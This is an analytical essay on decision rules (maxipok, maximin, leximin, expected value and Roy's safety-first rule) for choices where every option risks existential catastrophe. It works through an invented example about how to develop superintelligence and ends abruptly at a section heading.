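# Maxipok as a tie-breaker: minimizing the probability of existential catastrophe when every option could end in one

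## Options whose worst cases are equally catastrophic

Maxipok is a decision rule for choices in which humanity's whole future is at stake. The rule is to pick the option with the highest probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe, however mediocre. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed it in *Existential Risks* (2002) and restated it in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). In both papers he offered it as a rule of thumb for people who act out of concern for humankind as a whole, and contrasted it with the better-known rule maximin, which is to pick the option whose worst possible outcome is best.

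If every available option could end in an existential catastrophe, and all such catastrophes are equally bad, then the options share the same worst case and maximin ranks them equal. The chooser then needs a tie-breaker, a second rule used only when the first ranks the options equal. Maxipok is one candidate. Another is leximin, which extends maximin by comparing the second-worst outcomes, then the third-worst, and so on. A third is expected value, which accounts for how good the futures without a catastrophe are as well as how likely they are. These rules can favor different options.

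### Options, states and outcomes

Decision theory, the study of rational choice, usually represents a decision as a table. Each row is an option, and each column is a state of the world, a condition outside the chooser's control that affects how the options turn out. Each cell holds the outcome of one option in one state. Peterson, in *An Introduction to Decision Theory*, draws such a table for Christopher Columbus, who in September 1492 had to decide whether to sail west from the Canary Islands in search of a route to the Far East.

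| | His geography is correct | Some other land lies to the west | No land lies to the west |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sail west | Rich and famous | Famous but not rich | Dead |
| Do not sail | Status quo | Status quo | Status quo |

Columbus put the distance at 2,300 miles. It is actually about 12,200, farther than any ship of the time could carry provisions for, and he survived only because there was a continent in between. The voyage turned out well, but Peterson treats whether it was rational as a separate question. He calls a decision right if its actual outcome is at least as good as every other possible outcome, and rational if the chooser did what she had most reason to do given the information she had at the time. Maximin, maxipok and the other rules are meant to identify rational decisions, so the "Dead" cell counts even though Columbus survived.

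The states in such a table must not depend on the choice. *Ranking*, a chapter of an open online textbook, illustrates this with a story from the philosopher Jim Joyce. Someone offers to "protect" your parked car for $10, and you know that people who refuse tend to find their windshield smashed, which costs about $400 to repair. If the columns are "windshield broken" and "windshield intact", refusing looks better because it saves $10 in both. But refusing also makes the windshield more likely to be broken. A table with the columns "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" has the same flaw when the options affect how likely catastrophe is. In such cases it is simpler to drop the shared columns and list each option's possible outcomes with their probabilities.

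### Risk and ignorance

Decision theorists call a choice a decision under risk when the chooser knows these probabilities, and a decision under ignorance when she does not know them or they do not exist.

Peterson's example is heart surgery. In 1967 the surgeon Christiaan Barnard offered Louis Washkansky, who was dying of heart disease, the first human-to-human heart transplant. Barnard had only his experiments on animals to go by, so neither man could put a meaningful probability on success. Washkansky could still decide, because the operation dominated refusal, meaning it was at least as good whether or not the method worked. After thousands of transplants, the same choice is now a decision under risk. In the statistics that Peterson uses, 71.2% of patients live for an average of 14.8 years after the operation, 13.9% for 3.9 years and 7.8% for 2.1 years, while 7.1% die after about 18 days.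 Patients who decline can expect to live about 1.5 years.

With probabilities in hand one can calculate an option's expected value: multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add up the results. For an option A whose outcomes have values v₁ to vₙ and probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

EV(A) = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ.

If value is simply years of life, the transplant has an expected value of about 11, compared with 1.5 for refusal. A patient who maximizes expected value therefore chooses the transplant, despite the one-in-fourteen chance of dying almost at once. Peterson describes maximizing expected value as the most widely applied rule for decisions under risk.

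Authors use different terms, as Bradley (2014) remarks in *Decision Theory*. From here on, this report follows Peterson, who uses "ignorance" for cases where the chooser can list the outcomes but has no probabilities for them. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), calls this "uncertainty" and treats the danger of a catastrophe from artificial intelligence as a possible instance. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* uses "ignorance" for a worse condition, in which the chooser does not even know all the possible outcomes. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, distinguishes a middle case, where nobody knows the objective probabilities but the chooser can still form her own judgement of them. Unprecedented catastrophes usually fall into this middle case.

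### Maximin and its ties

Under maximin, the chooser finds the worst possible outcome of each option and picks the option whose worst outcome is best. Sunstein borrows an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner in which option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. A bullet is worse than a slap, so a follower of maximin picks B. She can do this without estimating how likely the bullet is or assigning numbers to the outcomes, because she only has to rank them from worst to best.

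Maximin can require giving up a large possible gain for a slightly better worst case. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares an option that yields 7 or 6 with one that yields 15 or 5. Maximin favours the first because its worst case is one point better, and it would do so even if the 5 had a probability of only 1%. Its defenders therefore limit when it applies. The political philosopher John Rawls, whose conditions Gardiner adapted, thought the rule most fitting when the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little for gains above the minimum that maximin secures, and could hardly accept some outcomes of the options she rejects.

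Maximin also cannot choose between options whose worst outcomes are equally bad. In the smallest example in *Ranking*, a student can party or study before an exam that may be difficult or easy. Partying is worth 1 to her either way, while studying is worth 2 if the exam is difficult and 1 if it is easy. The worst outcome of both options is 1, so maximin does not recommend either, although studying is never worse than partying and sometimes better. Dominance breaks this tie in favor of studying, but it cannot break ties where no option dominates another.

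If every option's worst outcome is a disaster for all of humanity, Rawls's reasons for using maximin no longer apply either. He had in mind someone who gives up some possible gains to guarantee a minimum she can live with. No option guarantees such a minimum when all of them could end in catastrophe.

### What counts as an existential catastrophe

Bostrom defines an existential catastrophe as an event in which intelligent life that began on Earth either dies out too early or survives but drastically and permanently loses its potential to develop well. MacAskill and Assadi still use this definition in *Beyond Existential Risk*, an article from the research organisation Forethought, though philosophers dispute exactly which outcomes it covers.

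Bostrom sorts these catastrophes into four classes using what he calls technological maturity, a level of economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. In human extinction, humanity dies out before reaching maturity. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches it, perhaps because civilization collapses for good or a stable global regime blocks further technological change. In flawed realization, humanity reaches maturity but in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed", as when unconscious machines inherit a rich and capable civilization that nobody is there to enjoy. In subsequent ruination, humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, but later developments permanently ruin them.

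"Humanity" in these definitions means Earth-originating intelligent life, so descendants who were no longer *Homo sapiens* could still count as survivors. Three of the four classes can leave people or their successors alive, and one of those three is a failure to develop. Bostrom concluded in 2002 that a failure to develop technological civilization would be an existential disaster in its own right. An option that avoids dangerous technology can therefore still carry existential risk.

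### One example, three verdicts

A hypothetical decision-maker must choose how the world will develop superintelligence, which is machine intelligence far beyond human intelligence. *Build now* means developing it at full speed, *pause* means halting development, and *single project* means that one authority builds it alone and nobody else may. The example and its numbers are invented.

Each option could end in a different existential catastrophe, and every such catastrophe has value 0. Build now could end in extinction caused by a badly programmed superintelligence, a scenario on Bostrom's 2002 list. Under Pause, the halt could become permanent stagnation. Single project could end in a flawed realization, in which the authority uses its mature technology badly and nobody can ever correct it.

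| Option | Existential catastrophe (value 0) | Worse OK outcome | Better OK outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 10% | 30%, value 50 | 60%, value 100 |
| Pause | 4% | 50%, value 40 | 46%, value 90 |
| Single project | 20% | 80%, value 60 | none |

The values lie on a scale with equal steps, so the improvement from 50 to 100 is as large as the one from 0 to 50. Expected value needs such a scale, but maximin does not. Under maximin, all three options tie because the worst outcome of each is worth 0. They would still tie if the probability of catastrophe under Pause were one in a billion, because maximin depends on which outcomes are possible but not on how likely they are.

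Dominance does not help either, because no option dominates another, whatever states of the world lie behind these outcomes. Pause cannot dominate Build now, since Build now sometimes yields 100 and Pause never does. Build now cannot dominate Pause, since it ends in catastrophe more often. Single project cannot dominate either of the others, since it never yields more than 60. Neither of them can dominate Single project, since it yields 60 with a probability of 80%, while the probability of yielding 60 or more is only 60% for Build now and 46% for Pause.

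The tie depends on giving every catastrophe the same value, which Bostrom's own comparison with maximin doesn't do. He points out that we can never eliminate existential risk completely, since a transition in the vacuum state that began in a remote galaxy a billion years ago could reach Earth at any moment and destroy it. He infers that a follower of maximin must choose whatever brings the greatest benefit on the assumption that extinction is imminent, and so ought to start partying, which he finds implausible. This inference requires a doomed world with a party to be better than a doomed world without one. Perhaps it is, but the difference is minute compared with the loss of the entire future, and the three-option example rounds it to zero. As a result, maximin recommends none of the options in that example, whereas in Bostrom's argument it recommends something silly. The rounding is still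 an idealization, and Bostrom himself allows that one existential catastrophe can be worse than another.

Leaving remote possibilities out of the table would also avoid the tie, but only if some option has no realistic path to catastrophe. Gardiner restricts maximin to realistic threats, which would hardly include a vacuum transition from a distant galaxy. In the example, however, even the safest option carries a 4% chance of catastrophe, which few people would dismiss as unrealistic with the whole future at stake.

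So a tie-breaker has to decide, and the choice of tie-breaker turns out to settle everything. Under leximin one sets the shared catastrophe aside and compares the second-worst outcomes, which are 60 for Single project, 50 for Build now and 40 for Pause. Single project comes first. Under maxipok one compares the probabilities of catastrophe, 4% for Pause against 10% and 20%, and picks Pause, which has a 96% chance of an OK outcome. The expected values are as follows:

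- Build now: 0.10 × 0 + 0.30 × 50 + 0.60 × 100 = 75
- Pause: 0.04 × 0 + 0.50 × 40 + 0.46 × 90 = 61.4
- Single project: 0.20 × 0 + 0.80 × 60 = 48

By that measure Build now is the best option.

The rules also differ in what the chooser needs to know. For leximin, she needs only a ranking of the outcomes, so she could apply it without knowing any probabilities. For maxipok, she needs to know which option has the lowest probability of catastrophe, but not the values of the OK outcomes. For expected value, she needs every number in the table. In this example, leximin ranks Single project first, while both other rules rank it last. Pause is first under maxipok and last under leximin.

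## The case for minimizing the probability of catastrophe

In the three-option example, Pause is the best option under maxipok because it offers the highest chance of an OK outcome. Anyone who accepts that choice has to believe that a six-percentage-point gain in safety over Build now matters more than the better futures Build now tends to bring. The usual argument for giving safety so much weight starts from the size of the future that a catastrophe would destroy.

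### The rule as Bostrom stated it

Bostrom's 2002 and 2013 versions of the rule differ slightly in wording but not in substance. Both times he called it at best a rule of thumb or a prima facie suggestion that other considerations can override, because preventing existential catastrophe is not the only moral end. That qualification gives him a reply to critics who find cases where the rule goes wrong.

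He wanted the rule to help altruists set priorities. He argued that people have limited time and money for doing good and easily waste them on "feel-good projects". Work on existential risk feels less rewarding, since nobody is suffering yet from a disaster that hasn't happened.

Bostrom also called maxipok "a kind of satisficing rule" in 2002. To satisfice is to settle for something good enough instead of looking for the best. Someone who follows maxipok accepts any OK outcome as good enough, but still maximizes the probability of getting one.

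That probability covers the whole future, so a policy that makes the next decade safer can still fail to minimize it. Bostrom compares humanity to a rocket in mid-air. If the crew burn only enough fuel to hover, the rocket will crash when the fuel runs out. They would do better to burn more and escape Earth's gravity. In the three-option example, the 4% for Pause therefore has to include the chance that the halt never ends.

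### From the size of the future to the weight of small risks

Bostrom gives the fuller version of the argument in the 2013 paper. He assumes that a person's life usually has significant positive value and that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one. He also assumes that a life counts the same whenever it takes place, and whether or not the person already exists. He makes these assumptions for simplicity and says one could relax them.

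If these assumptions hold, most of the loss in an existential catastrophe is the lives that would have come later. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believed that most people see the greater difference between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because civilization is only a few thousand years old and the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years.

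Bostrom next gives three estimates of how much life the future could contain, and treats each as conservative given its assumptions.

| Who lives, and where | Size of the possible future |
|---|---|
| Biological humans on Earth | 10¹⁶ lives |
| Biological humans across the accessible universe | 10³⁴ years of life |
| Minds running on computers across the accessible universe | 10⁵⁴ years of experience, or 10⁵² lives |

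The first figure is based on a population of a billion lasting a billion years. That is 10¹⁸ years of life, or 10¹⁶ lives of about a century each. For the second, Bostrom assumes that for every thousand stars there is one planet that a billion people could inhabit for a billion years. For the third, he assumes that a single star can power 10⁴² computer operations per second and that a human brain performs 10¹⁷, so one star could sustain 10²⁵ minds. Several of these inputs are guesses, as he says about the number of habitable planets, but errors of a few orders of magnitude would hardly affect the conclusion.

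He then multiplies the loss by a change in its probability. Take the smallest figure, 10¹⁶ lives, and suppose that someone lowers the probability of catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point, which is 10⁻⁸. The expected gain is

10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives,

or a hundred times a million lives. With the largest figure, even absurdly small changes count. Bostrom gives the estimate of 10⁵² lives only a 1% chance of being right and considers a reduction of one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, which is 10⁻²⁰. He puts the result at a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10²⁰. His own numbers actually give 10⁵² × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰, so he seems to have understated his case by a factor of ten billion.

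By the same arithmetic, if 10¹⁶ lives are at stake, saving a billion people for certain is worth as much as lowering the probability of catastrophe by 10⁻⁷, or one hundred-thousandth of a percentage point. Saving that many people would almost certainly shift existential risk by more than this, up or down. Bostrom suggests that one might therefore care more about this effect on risk than about the billion lives. If effects on existential risk far outweigh all others, a chooser can compare options by their probability of catastrophe alone. "Given certain assumptions", as he puts it, making the right decision comes down to following maxipok.

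Bostrom acknowledges in a note that this kind of reasoning has unsolved problems with infinite values and extremely small chances. Many people will balk at letting a 10⁻²⁰ change in probability outweigh a billion certain lives. But the case for maxipok does not always need such tiny chances. Pause and Build now differ by six percentage points in the probability of catastrophe, which at 10¹⁶ lives comes to 6 × 10¹⁴ lives in expectation.

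A more serious gap is that the calculation compares existential risk only with ordinary goods, such as saving people alive today, and does not compare one OK future with another. Two OK futures could also differ in value by an astronomical amount, and the size of the future would then be a reason to care about that difference too. Bostrom's argument supports choosing Pause over Build now if the surviving futures are roughly equal in value, or if the differences between them are small compared with the loss in a catastrophe. Neither condition holds in the three-option example, so expected value favors Build now.

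### Reasons that do not depend on counting lives

People who reject the assumption that the value of future lives adds up can still have reasons to avoid existential catastrophe. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who sees the future of humanity as a vast shared project to which we owe some loyalty. The project includes the search for knowledge, the arts and the hope for a more just society. An existential catastrophe would end or drastically limit it. Bostrom adds that such a catastrophe would frustrate many people's strong preferences, and that we may have a duty to pass on what earlier generations left us.

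These views support the aim of the rule more than the rule itself. Someone loyal to the human project has a strong reason to keep it going, but she may also care a great deal about how it goes, and Adams's view doesn't require her to put survival first whenever the two conflict. Bostrom accepts that the priority of existential risk may vary substantially between moral theories. He cites the philosopher James Lenman, who argued that it hardly matters when humanity dies out, as long as it isn't too soon.

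Bostrom also argues that we may be badly confused about which futures would be best, and that perhaps we cannot yet imagine them. If so, he argues, it is valuable to preserve humanity's ability to work this out later and steer accordingly, and any existential catastrophe would destroy that ability. This fits maxipok well, because its followers do not have to rank the OK futures in advance and can leave that to successors who may know better.

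The argument works only for OK outcomes that later generations can still improve. A flawed realization, in Bostrom's sense, achieves only a small part of the possible value, so a future locked in at half the possible value would seem to count as OK. Maxipok treats that future as equal to one that later generations could improve.

### Partying, and a tie that never ends

Bostrom claims that followers of maximin should start partying. Whether they should depends on how finely one describes the outcomes, as a table with two options shows.

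| | A vacuum transition arrives tonight | No vacuum transition arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Party | Extinction after a party | A long future, less well protected |
| Work on safety | Extinction after a day's work | A long future, better protected |

The columns are legitimate states because nothing we do affects a transition that began in a distant galaxy. The worst outcome in each row is extinction, shown on the left. If extinction after a party is even slightly better than extinction after a day's work, maximin requires choosing the party, however much better the day's work would be if no transition occurs. But if we label both outcomes on the left "extinction" and value them equally, the options tie under maximin.

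Maximin fails whether outcomes are described finely or coarsely. Fine descriptions let the quality of humanity's last evening decide policy for the whole future, while coarse ones make the rule useless when the stakes are highest. Bostrom's criticism is therefore right in spirit even for someone who thinks all extinctions are equally bad. He exempts the principle Rawls made famous, which economists also call maximin and which favors the society whose worst-off classes have the best prospects. Because that principle compares groups of people, the possibility of a vacuum transition need not affect it.

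If all catastrophes have equal value, the tie is also permanent. Humanity cannot escape it by finding a better option, because every option could end in the vacuum transition. Scientists cannot establish that any option has exactly zero risk. Bostrom points out that an analysis that finds a tiny probability of disaster may contain a hidden mistake, and the chance of a mistake can easily exceed that probability. The risk does not come only from remote possibilities, either. In 2013 Bostrom wrote that people who had examined the question typically put the total existential risk for this century at 10–20%, though he stressed that such estimates rest heavily on subjective judgement.

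Suppose someone adopts the rule "maximin first, then maxipok to break ties". Every option has the same worst outcome, so maximin eliminates nothing, and she picks the option with the highest probability of an OK outcome. This happens in every decision, so her rule is just maxipok.

Applying maximin first and using maxipok to break ties would differ very little from using maxipok alone, even if some options were perfectly safe. If only one option were perfectly safe, maximin and maxipok would both select it, since its worst outcome is OK and its probability of an OK outcome is 100%. The maximin stage would matter only if two or more options were perfectly safe, because maximin would then favor the one with the better worst case, while maxipok would rank them equal.

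If extinction is a possible outcome of every option, the permanent tie extends to everyday choices. Someone who applied the two-stage rule to everything would have to choose even her lunch by its effect on existential risk. Bostrom avoids this because he meant maxipok only for people acting out of concern for humankind as a whole.

So nobody can defend maxipok in this role as a minor supplement to maximin. It needs a justification as the main rule, and Bostrom's own justification is awkward here because it relies on the enormous expected value of reducing existential risk. A person who accepts that argument already compares options by expected value, and she might as well keep doing so when the futures that avoid catastrophe differ in value.

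She could instead appeal to the caution that attracted her to maximin. If she can't improve the worst case, she can at least make it less likely. This argument doesn't require her to put a value on the future. But a defender of leximin can claim to extend the same caution by improving the second-worst outcome, which in the example means choosing Single project.

### Expected utility with only two values

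Maxipok can look like a special rule for the end of the world. Mathematically it is an ordinary case of expected utility theory, whose basic advice the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives as "choose the act with the highest expected utility". A utility is a number that represents how good an outcome is for the purposes of the decision. Give every OK outcome a utility of 1 and every existential catastrophe a utility of 0. The expected utility of an option A is then

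EU(A) = P(OK) × 1 + P(catastrophe) × 0 = P(OK).

Maximizing expected utility with these numbers is the same as maximizing the probability of an OK outcome. In the three-option example, the values from 40 to 100 in the original table all become 1, so Build now scores 0.90, Pause 0.96 and Single project 0.80.

The ranking of the options doesn't depend on the choice of 1 and 0. If OK outcomes have utility u and catastrophes have any lower utility c, the expected utility of an option is c + (u − c) × P(OK), which always increases with P(OK). With only two grades of outcome, the ranking is therefore the same whether a catastrophe means the loss of 10¹⁶ lives or 10⁵². The size of the future matters only in that it can help to justify using two grades, by making the differences within each grade look small.

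Ranking options by their probability of an OK outcome guarantees some consistency. Once every option has such a probability, the chooser can compare any two of them. If she ranks A above B and B above C, she must also rank A above C, because she is ordering them by a single number. She also satisfies the other axioms of expected utility theory, since she is maximizing an expected utility. Ties are rare, because two options tie only if their probabilities of catastrophe are exactly equal.

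The drawback is that maxipok treats all OK outcomes as equally good. Imagine two versions of Pause, each with a 4% risk of catastrophe. The first otherwise leads to a future worth 40 and the second to one worth 90. Everyone would prefer the second, but maxipok ranks them equal. One could add a third rule to break such ties, for example by choosing the option with the higher expected value, but it would apply only when the probabilities of catastrophe matched exactly. If the first version were safer by one part in a billion, maxipok would still rank it higher, which raises the question of whether safety deserves absolute priority.

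The chooser also treats all catastrophes as equally bad. Bostrom mentions in a note that some conditions may be much worse than death or nonexistence, but he leaves them out of his analysis. If the only utilities are 1 and 0, a 3.9% chance of permanent torment for everyone counts as better than a 4% chance of painless extinction. The tie under maximin came from the same simplification, so a person who rejects that simplification no longer has a tie to break.

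### Roy's safety-first rule for investors

Economists had studied a similar rule long before Bostrom. In *Safety First and the Holding of Assets* (1952), the British economist A. D. Roy proposed that an investor should set a disaster level d, perhaps the loss that would bankrupt her, and choose among risky assets to minimize the probability of a return at or below d. Any return above d is acceptable, just as any outcome short of existential catastrophe is OK under maxipok.

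An investor rarely knows the whole distribution of returns, but she may be able to estimate its mean m and its variance, which measures how widely the returns spread around the mean. *Safety Third* (Pav, 2015) explains how Roy used these two numbers to derive an upper bound on the probability of disaster. He relied on Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance. Under this inequality, the probability that a return lies at least k standard deviations from the mean, in either direction, is at most 1/k², where the standard deviation s is the square root of the variance.

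Provided that d is below m, a return can reach the disaster level only by falling short of the mean by at least m − d. That distance equals (m − d)/s standard deviations. Putting this in place of k gives

P(return ≤ d) ≤ s²/(m − d)² = variance/(m − d)².

To make the bound as small as possible, the investor picks the asset with the highest ratio (m − d)/s.

As an invented example, suppose she regards a loss of 10% as a disaster. Fund A has a mean return of 5% and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so its ratio is 15/5 = 3 and the probability of disaster is at most 1/9, or about 11%. Fund B has a mean return of 10% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so its ratio is 20/10 = 2 and the probability of disaster is at most 1/4, or 25%. She chooses A because its bound is lower, although B earns twice as much on average.

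These bounds are crude. If returns are normally distributed, the actual probabilities are about 0.1% for A and 2.3% for B. The order is the same, and Pav notes that for normal returns a higher ratio always means a lower probability of disaster. For other distributions, the ratio can mislead. In one of his examples, an asset has a mean return of 0.1% and a standard deviation of 1%, and the disaster level is zero, so the ratio is 0.1. A second asset is identical except for a one-in-ten-thousand chance of an extra 25%. It is never worse than the first, but its ratio is lower, at 0.0995, because the rare gain raises the standard deviation proportionally more than the mean.

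An investor who minimized the actual probability of disaster would not make this mistake. If one asset is at least as likely as another to exceed any given level of return, it is also at least as likely to exceed d. For the same reason, people who follow maxipok may be indifferent between an option that is better in this sense and one that is worse, but they will never strictly prefer the worse one. However, they have to work with the probability itself and cannot use Roy's shortcut. An investor can estimate a mean and a variance from past returns, but humanity has no series of past existential catastrophes to estimate from.

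Roy did not present his rule as a form of expected utility theory. Pav quotes Roy's remark that a man seeking advice "will not be grateful for the suggestion that he maximise expected utility", but suggests that a single-step utility function might represent the rule. This is the two-valued function again, with its step at d. Levy and Sarnat (1972) had already made the connection in their title, *Safety First: An Expected Utility Principle*.

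Such a function makes sense for some people. Pav imagines a fund manager whose clients will withdraw their money if he falls short of his benchmark next month, so he may care only about whether he beats it. *Portfolio selection with limited downside risk* (Jansen, 2000) suggests that it may be better to treat all returns below a survival threshold as equally risky. Both cases need a real threshold, where the investor's situation changes abruptly. Without one, Pav warns, a rule that sorts returns into only two classes gives no protection against the most severe losses.

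An investor who cares about the threshold usually cares about her wealth as well. Arzac (1974), in *Utility Analysis of Chance-Constrained Portfolio Selection*, examines a utility function for this more common case. Utility rises with wealth as usual, but the investor subtracts a fixed penalty if her wealth falls below the survival level. Her expected utility is then

expected wealth − penalty × probability of ruin.

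Arzac draws on a proof by Harry Markowitz, a founder of portfolio theory. Markowitz showed that an investor who accepts the axioms of expected utility theory and considers only expected wealth and the probability of ruin must rank assets by a formula of this kind.

In the three-option example, the formula gives Build now a score of 75 minus 10% of the penalty and Pause a score of 61.4 minus 4% of it. The two are equal at a penalty of about 227, which means valuing a catastrophe at about −227 on a scale where the best future is worth 100. Pause wins above that penalty, as it does under maxipok, and Build now wins below it, as it does under expected value. Single project loses at any penalty because it has the lowest expected value and the highest risk.

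Some investors prefer a seemingly moderate version of safety first, in which they set a ceiling on the probability of ruin and maximize expected wealth below it. The result depends heavily on where they set the ceiling. If the decision-maker in the example tolerates at most a 10% risk of catastrophe, she chooses Build now. At 5% she must choose Pause, and at 3% she has no permissible option. Arzac objects that under a fixed ceiling, no gain is large enough to compensate for even the slightest increase in risk above it. This violates two axioms of expected utility theory, continuity and independence, so no utility function can represent the rule.

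## The case for comparing the next-worst outcomes

A cautious person whose options all share the same worst outcome can still care about the next-worst one. A catastrophe would be equally bad whatever she chose, but if none happens, the worst she could get from Single project is better than the worst she could get from any other option. This is why leximin favors Single project.

She only needs to rank the outcomes to make this choice, without assigning them probabilities. This is an advantage over both maxipok and expected value for catastrophes that have never happened before.

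The strength of this argument depends on what "second-worst" means. One can list each distinct outcome of an option once, or list it once for every state in which it occurs. This choice determines whether leximin favors the riskiest option or the safest.

### Listing each outcome once

Economists who use the first method describe an option only by the set of outcomes it might produce. *Ranking Sets of Objects* (Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik, 2001) gives two reasons for this. There may be too many states to keep track of, and the number of states that lead to an outcome may reflect only an arbitrary way of dividing them up. *Uncertainty with ordinal likelihood information* (Alcalde-Unzu, Arlegi and Ballester, 2012) credits Pattanaik and Peleg with a leximin rule of this kind.

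In the three-option example, this version ignores that catastrophe is five times as likely under Single project as under Pause. It would still favor Single project if the risk were 99%. It can also rank an option lower for being safer. For example, a reform called the Supervised project might let a court correct some of the authority's worst mistakes, turning half of the catastrophes under Single project into futures worth 40 and changing nothing else. The Supervised project dominates Single project, because it is at least as good in every state and better in some. But its second-worst outcome is worth 40 instead of 60, so leximin over distinct outcomes ranks it lower. No cautious person should accept a rule that ranks an option lower for preventing half of its catastrophes.

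Other rules based only on sets of outcomes also have difficulties. Barberà and colleagues present a theorem by Kannai and Peleg about two plausible conditions. The first is that adding an outcome better than everything in a set improves the set, and adding one worse than everything in it makes the set worse. The second is that if one set is better than another, adding the same new outcome to both must not reverse their order. If there are at least six outcomes, all of different value, no complete and transitive ranking of sets can satisfy both conditions. The three-option example contains exactly six values.

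Leximin over distinct outcomes breaks the second condition. An option that yields 50 or 90 is better than one that always yields 50. But if 100 becomes a possible outcome of both, the first option's second-worst outcome is 90 and the other's is 100, so the order reverses.

Partial knowledge of likelihoods does not necessarily help. Alcalde-Unzu and colleagues study a chooser who can rank each option's outcomes from most to least likely, but cannot compare likelihoods between options. In the three-option example, this chooser would know that catastrophe is the least likely outcome of every option, but could not tell a 4% risk of it from a 20% risk.

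### Fifty equally likely states

Under the second method, the chooser lists each option's outcome in every state, including repeats, and sorts each list from worst to best. She then compares two options' lists place by place and prefers the option with the better outcome at the first place where they differ.

All the probabilities in the three-option example are multiples of 2%, so we can cut the example into 50 equally likely states. Catastrophe then fills five states for Build now, two for Pause and ten for Single project. The sorted lists look like this:

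| Place in the sorted list | 1–2 | 3–5 | 6–10 | 11–20 | 21–27 | 28–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Pause | 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 90 |
| Single project | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The options tie at the first two places. At the third, Pause has 40 and the others have 0, so Pause ranks first. Build now beats Single project at the sixth place, 50 to 0. Leximin over states therefore ranks the three options in the same order as maxipok, and Single project drops from first to last.

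The same thing happens whenever the states are equally likely, all catastrophes are equally bad, and every OK outcome is better than a catastrophe. Suppose that there are n states, and that option A ends in catastrophe in a of them and option B in b of them, where a is smaller than b. Both lists begin with a catastrophes. At place a + 1, A has an OK outcome and B has another catastrophe, so leximin favors A. Maxipok favors A too, because

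P(OK under A) = 1 − a/n > 1 − b/n = P(OK under B).

The values of the OK outcomes don't affect this. If some catastrophes are worse than others, maxipok and leximin can disagree, because leximin then compares the worst catastrophes first.

If a = b, the options tie under maxipok, but leximin then compares their OK outcomes. For example, the previous section described two equally risky versions of Pause, and leximin favors the one that leads to the better future if no catastrophe occurs.

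Under these conditions, leximin is maxipok with an added tie-breaker, and that tie-breaker is very cautious. Compare two options that each end in catastrophe in two of the 50 states. The first yields 41 in all the others. The second yields 40 in one state and 100 in the remaining 47. Leximin favors the first because its third-worst outcome is 41 rather than 40, although its expected value is about 39 and the second's is about 95. A follower of maxipok would do better to break such ties by expected value.

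### How many states are there?

The 50 states came from the probabilities in the table, so a defender of leximin who wants to avoid probabilities needs another way to list the states.

The best formal argument that she can manage is by the economist Eric Maskin. Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, asks which rule a person should follow if she knows the possible states but has no probabilities for them. He requires that her rule meet five conditions:

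- It ranks all the options consistently.
- It never selects an option that another one dominates.
- It doesn't depend on how we label the states.
- Adding states in which all the options turn out equally well changes nothing.
- Only the order of the outcomes matters, so the numbers 40, 50 and 60 could just as well be 1, 2 and 3.

Maskin proves that if outcomes come in infinitely many grades, only two rules meet the conditions. One is leximin, and the other is its mirror image, which compares the best outcomes first, then the second-best, and so on. To exclude the mirror image, he adds the condition that in at least one decision the chooser rejects an option whose best outcome is better than that of the option she picks. This requires very little caution, but together with the other conditions it commits her to leximin in every decision. She can't be moderately cautious, because a ranking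 of outcomes alone gives her no way to weigh a large gain against a small loss.

Maxipok fails two of these conditions. It allows choosing a dominated option if that option's risk of catastrophe is no higher. It also requires knowing where the line between catastrophe and OK outcomes lies, which a ranking alone does not show.

Maskin's fourth condition also gives leximin an advantage over maximin. All the options turn out equally badly if a distant vacuum transition arrives. Under leximin, we can ignore that state and compare the options in the remaining states, whereas under maximin the options always tie.

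The weak point is the number of states. Maskin discusses another condition, the deletion of repetitious states, which says that dividing a state into substates should not affect the choice. He writes that this condition captures the idea of complete ignorance better than any other property, since a person who knows nothing about a state's likelihood has no reason to give it more weight just because it is described in more detail.

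Leximin over states violates this condition. Suppose that Pause fails in two states in which the other options succeed, and an analyst then distinguishes three political routes to each failure. The two states become six, and the total rises to 54. Pause then ends in catastrophe in six states, Build now still in five and Single project still in ten. At the sixth place in the sorted lists, Build now has 50 and Pause has 0, so leximin switches from Pause to Build now, although nothing in the world has changed. Someone with probabilities would divide the original 4% among the six new states, so the total for Pause would still be 4% and maxipok would still favor it.

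Leximin does satisfy a weaker version of the condition, which Maskin uses when outcomes come in only a few grades. This version requires that dividing states make no difference only when no outcome of one option is exactly as good as any outcome of another. In those cases the options have different worst outcomes, so plain maximin already decides between them. A tie-breaker is needed only when the options share a worst outcome, and the weaker condition doesn't cover those cases.

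Requiring the full condition does not justify preferring Pause either. Maskin cites a theorem by Arrow and Hurwicz that a rule can depend only on each option's best and worst outcomes if it satisfies the full condition, ranks all options consistently, ignores labels and respects a weak form of dominance. In the three-option example, all the worst outcomes are 0 and the best are 100, 90 and 60, so such a rule must rank Build now at least as high as the other two.

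A defender of leximin therefore has to choose between listing each outcome once and counting states. Listing outcomes requires no probabilities, but it leads her to Single project and can make her prefer an option to a safer one that dominates it. If she counts states, she needs a reason to divide them one way rather than another. The obvious reason is that the resulting states are equally likely, but if she can say that, she already has the probabilities that maxipok requires.

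### Two reasons to dwell on the worst case

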